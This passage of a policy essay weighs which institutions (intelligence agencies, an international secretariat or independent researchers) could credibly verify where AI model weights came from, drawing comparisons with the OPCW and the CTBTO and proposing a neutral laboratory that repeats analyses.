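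Later in 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several. Without the new power, the OPCW could have confirmed the attacks but not said who carried them out. But the power also made the OPCW easier to portray as a party to the dispute. Russia opposed the change and rejects the findings.

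An AI laboratory should avoid assigning blame, at least at first. A finding that a state broke its obligations would usually rest on evidence from outside the model, which is the evidence the laboratory would know least about, so making that finding would put its reputation for neutrality at risk.

### The case for independent researchers

DePue did not need permission to investigate. A government might have withheld the findings to protect a source or a trade truce, and an international body might have waited months for its members to agree.

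Researchers can check governments' claims in other fields too. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* compared the US accusation with satellite images and found no seismic events at China's test site in public databases. The nearest event it mentions was a magnitude 4.1 tremor about 200 kilometres away, which it described as probably unrelated. The CTBTO's stations had recorded the two weaker events, which shows that researchers with only public records can miss such events.

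The equivalent gap in model forensics is the lack of access to the developer's own records, such as training logs and cloud contracts, which Unemployment Labs had no right to demand. Private researchers also choose their own targets. DePue used to work for OpenAI, which competes with all four companies. Those companies could cite that as a reason to doubt the choice of subject, although it doesn't affect whether the weights match. Nobody can require a private group to examine American models with equal care or to correct its mistakes.

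### Proposals and what exists now

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need an international authority like the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies, by checking whether each state's regulator was enforcing common standards, roughly as the UN's aviation agency does. This would cost less, but it would be a poor way to catch a government that was hiding its own training run.

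Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors rerun developers' jobs in a computing facility that all sides trust. A jointly trusted AI system could also examine secret material and report only the answer. Baker and colleagues likewise want small, jointly secured clusters for this kind of work. A laboratory that examined only published weights could open much sooner than any of these, because it would have no secrets to protect.

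For now, the closest thing to such a laboratory is the network of national AI safety and security institutes that nine countries and the European Union founded in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. The institutes have jointly tested AI models and compared their methods. Without new powers, several of them could repeat DePue's analysis, exchange models of known origin for blind trials and keep verified copies of important releases.

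National AI safety institutes could not demand records from a foreign developer, and China would have reason to question their neutrality. The American institute, for example, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip export controls. Singapore has good relations with both the United States and China, which could make it a suitable host for a neutral laboratory, but several of the chip-smuggling allegations involve companies there.

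### Comparing the options

| | Intelligence agency | International secretariat | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Published and stolen weights, intercepts, informants | Published weights, and whatever a treaty or its members provide | Published weights and public records |
| **Credibility** | High with allies, low with the accused | Highest, if rival states help to run it | Depends on whether others can repeat the work |
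| **Speed** | Days for its own government | Weeks for a measurement, years if members obstruct | Weeks or months |
| **Secrecy** | Can protect sources and tests | Can hear the accused in private, but leaks are likelier with staff from many states | Little, and publishing a test helps developers evade it |
| **Cost** | Small if added to existing work | New staff and equipment | Low, but funding may be unreliable |

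The analysis would not be expensive. A dozen servers with eight chips each would cost about $6.7 million at the $70,000 per chip that Unemployment Labs assumes. Thirty staff at $300,000 each, including overheads, would add $9 million a year. The CTBTO, by comparison, spends roughly $130 million a year. Examining published weights would also cost far less than inspecting data centres.

### Dividing the work

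No single institution has both the secret intelligence needed to find a suspicious model and the credibility to convince the accused. States and researchers should therefore supply leads, and a neutral laboratory should repeat their analysis on the same weights.

A state would submit the model's hash and a narrow claim, for example that the starting weights came from a Blackwell GPU, without having to reveal its sources. The laboratory would take the file from its own archive, and analysts who hadn't heard the claim would look for a match. The developer would see the result and have a fixed period to reply, in confidence if the reply included trade secrets. The laboratory would then send every member its finding at the same time, along with the error rate and any disagreement among its analysts.

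States will submit only the results that suit them, so repeating the same test is not enough. An agency that examines 50 innocent developers with a test that gives a false match 2% of the time has a 64% chance of finding at least one match. If it reports that match and omits the other developers, repeating the test will only reproduce the error. The agency should have to disclose how many models it examined, and the laboratory should use a second method or weights that the first search left out.

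The laboratory would also need chips of each type for physical checks. Scientists in China can use any computer to calculate what a Blackwell would produce, but they can't easily import a Blackwell to check the calculation. If the laboratory let them run the test on its chips, they could see for themselves whether the rows matched. Chinese officials could then dispute where the chips had been or who had paid for them, but would find it harder to dismiss the match as an American invention.
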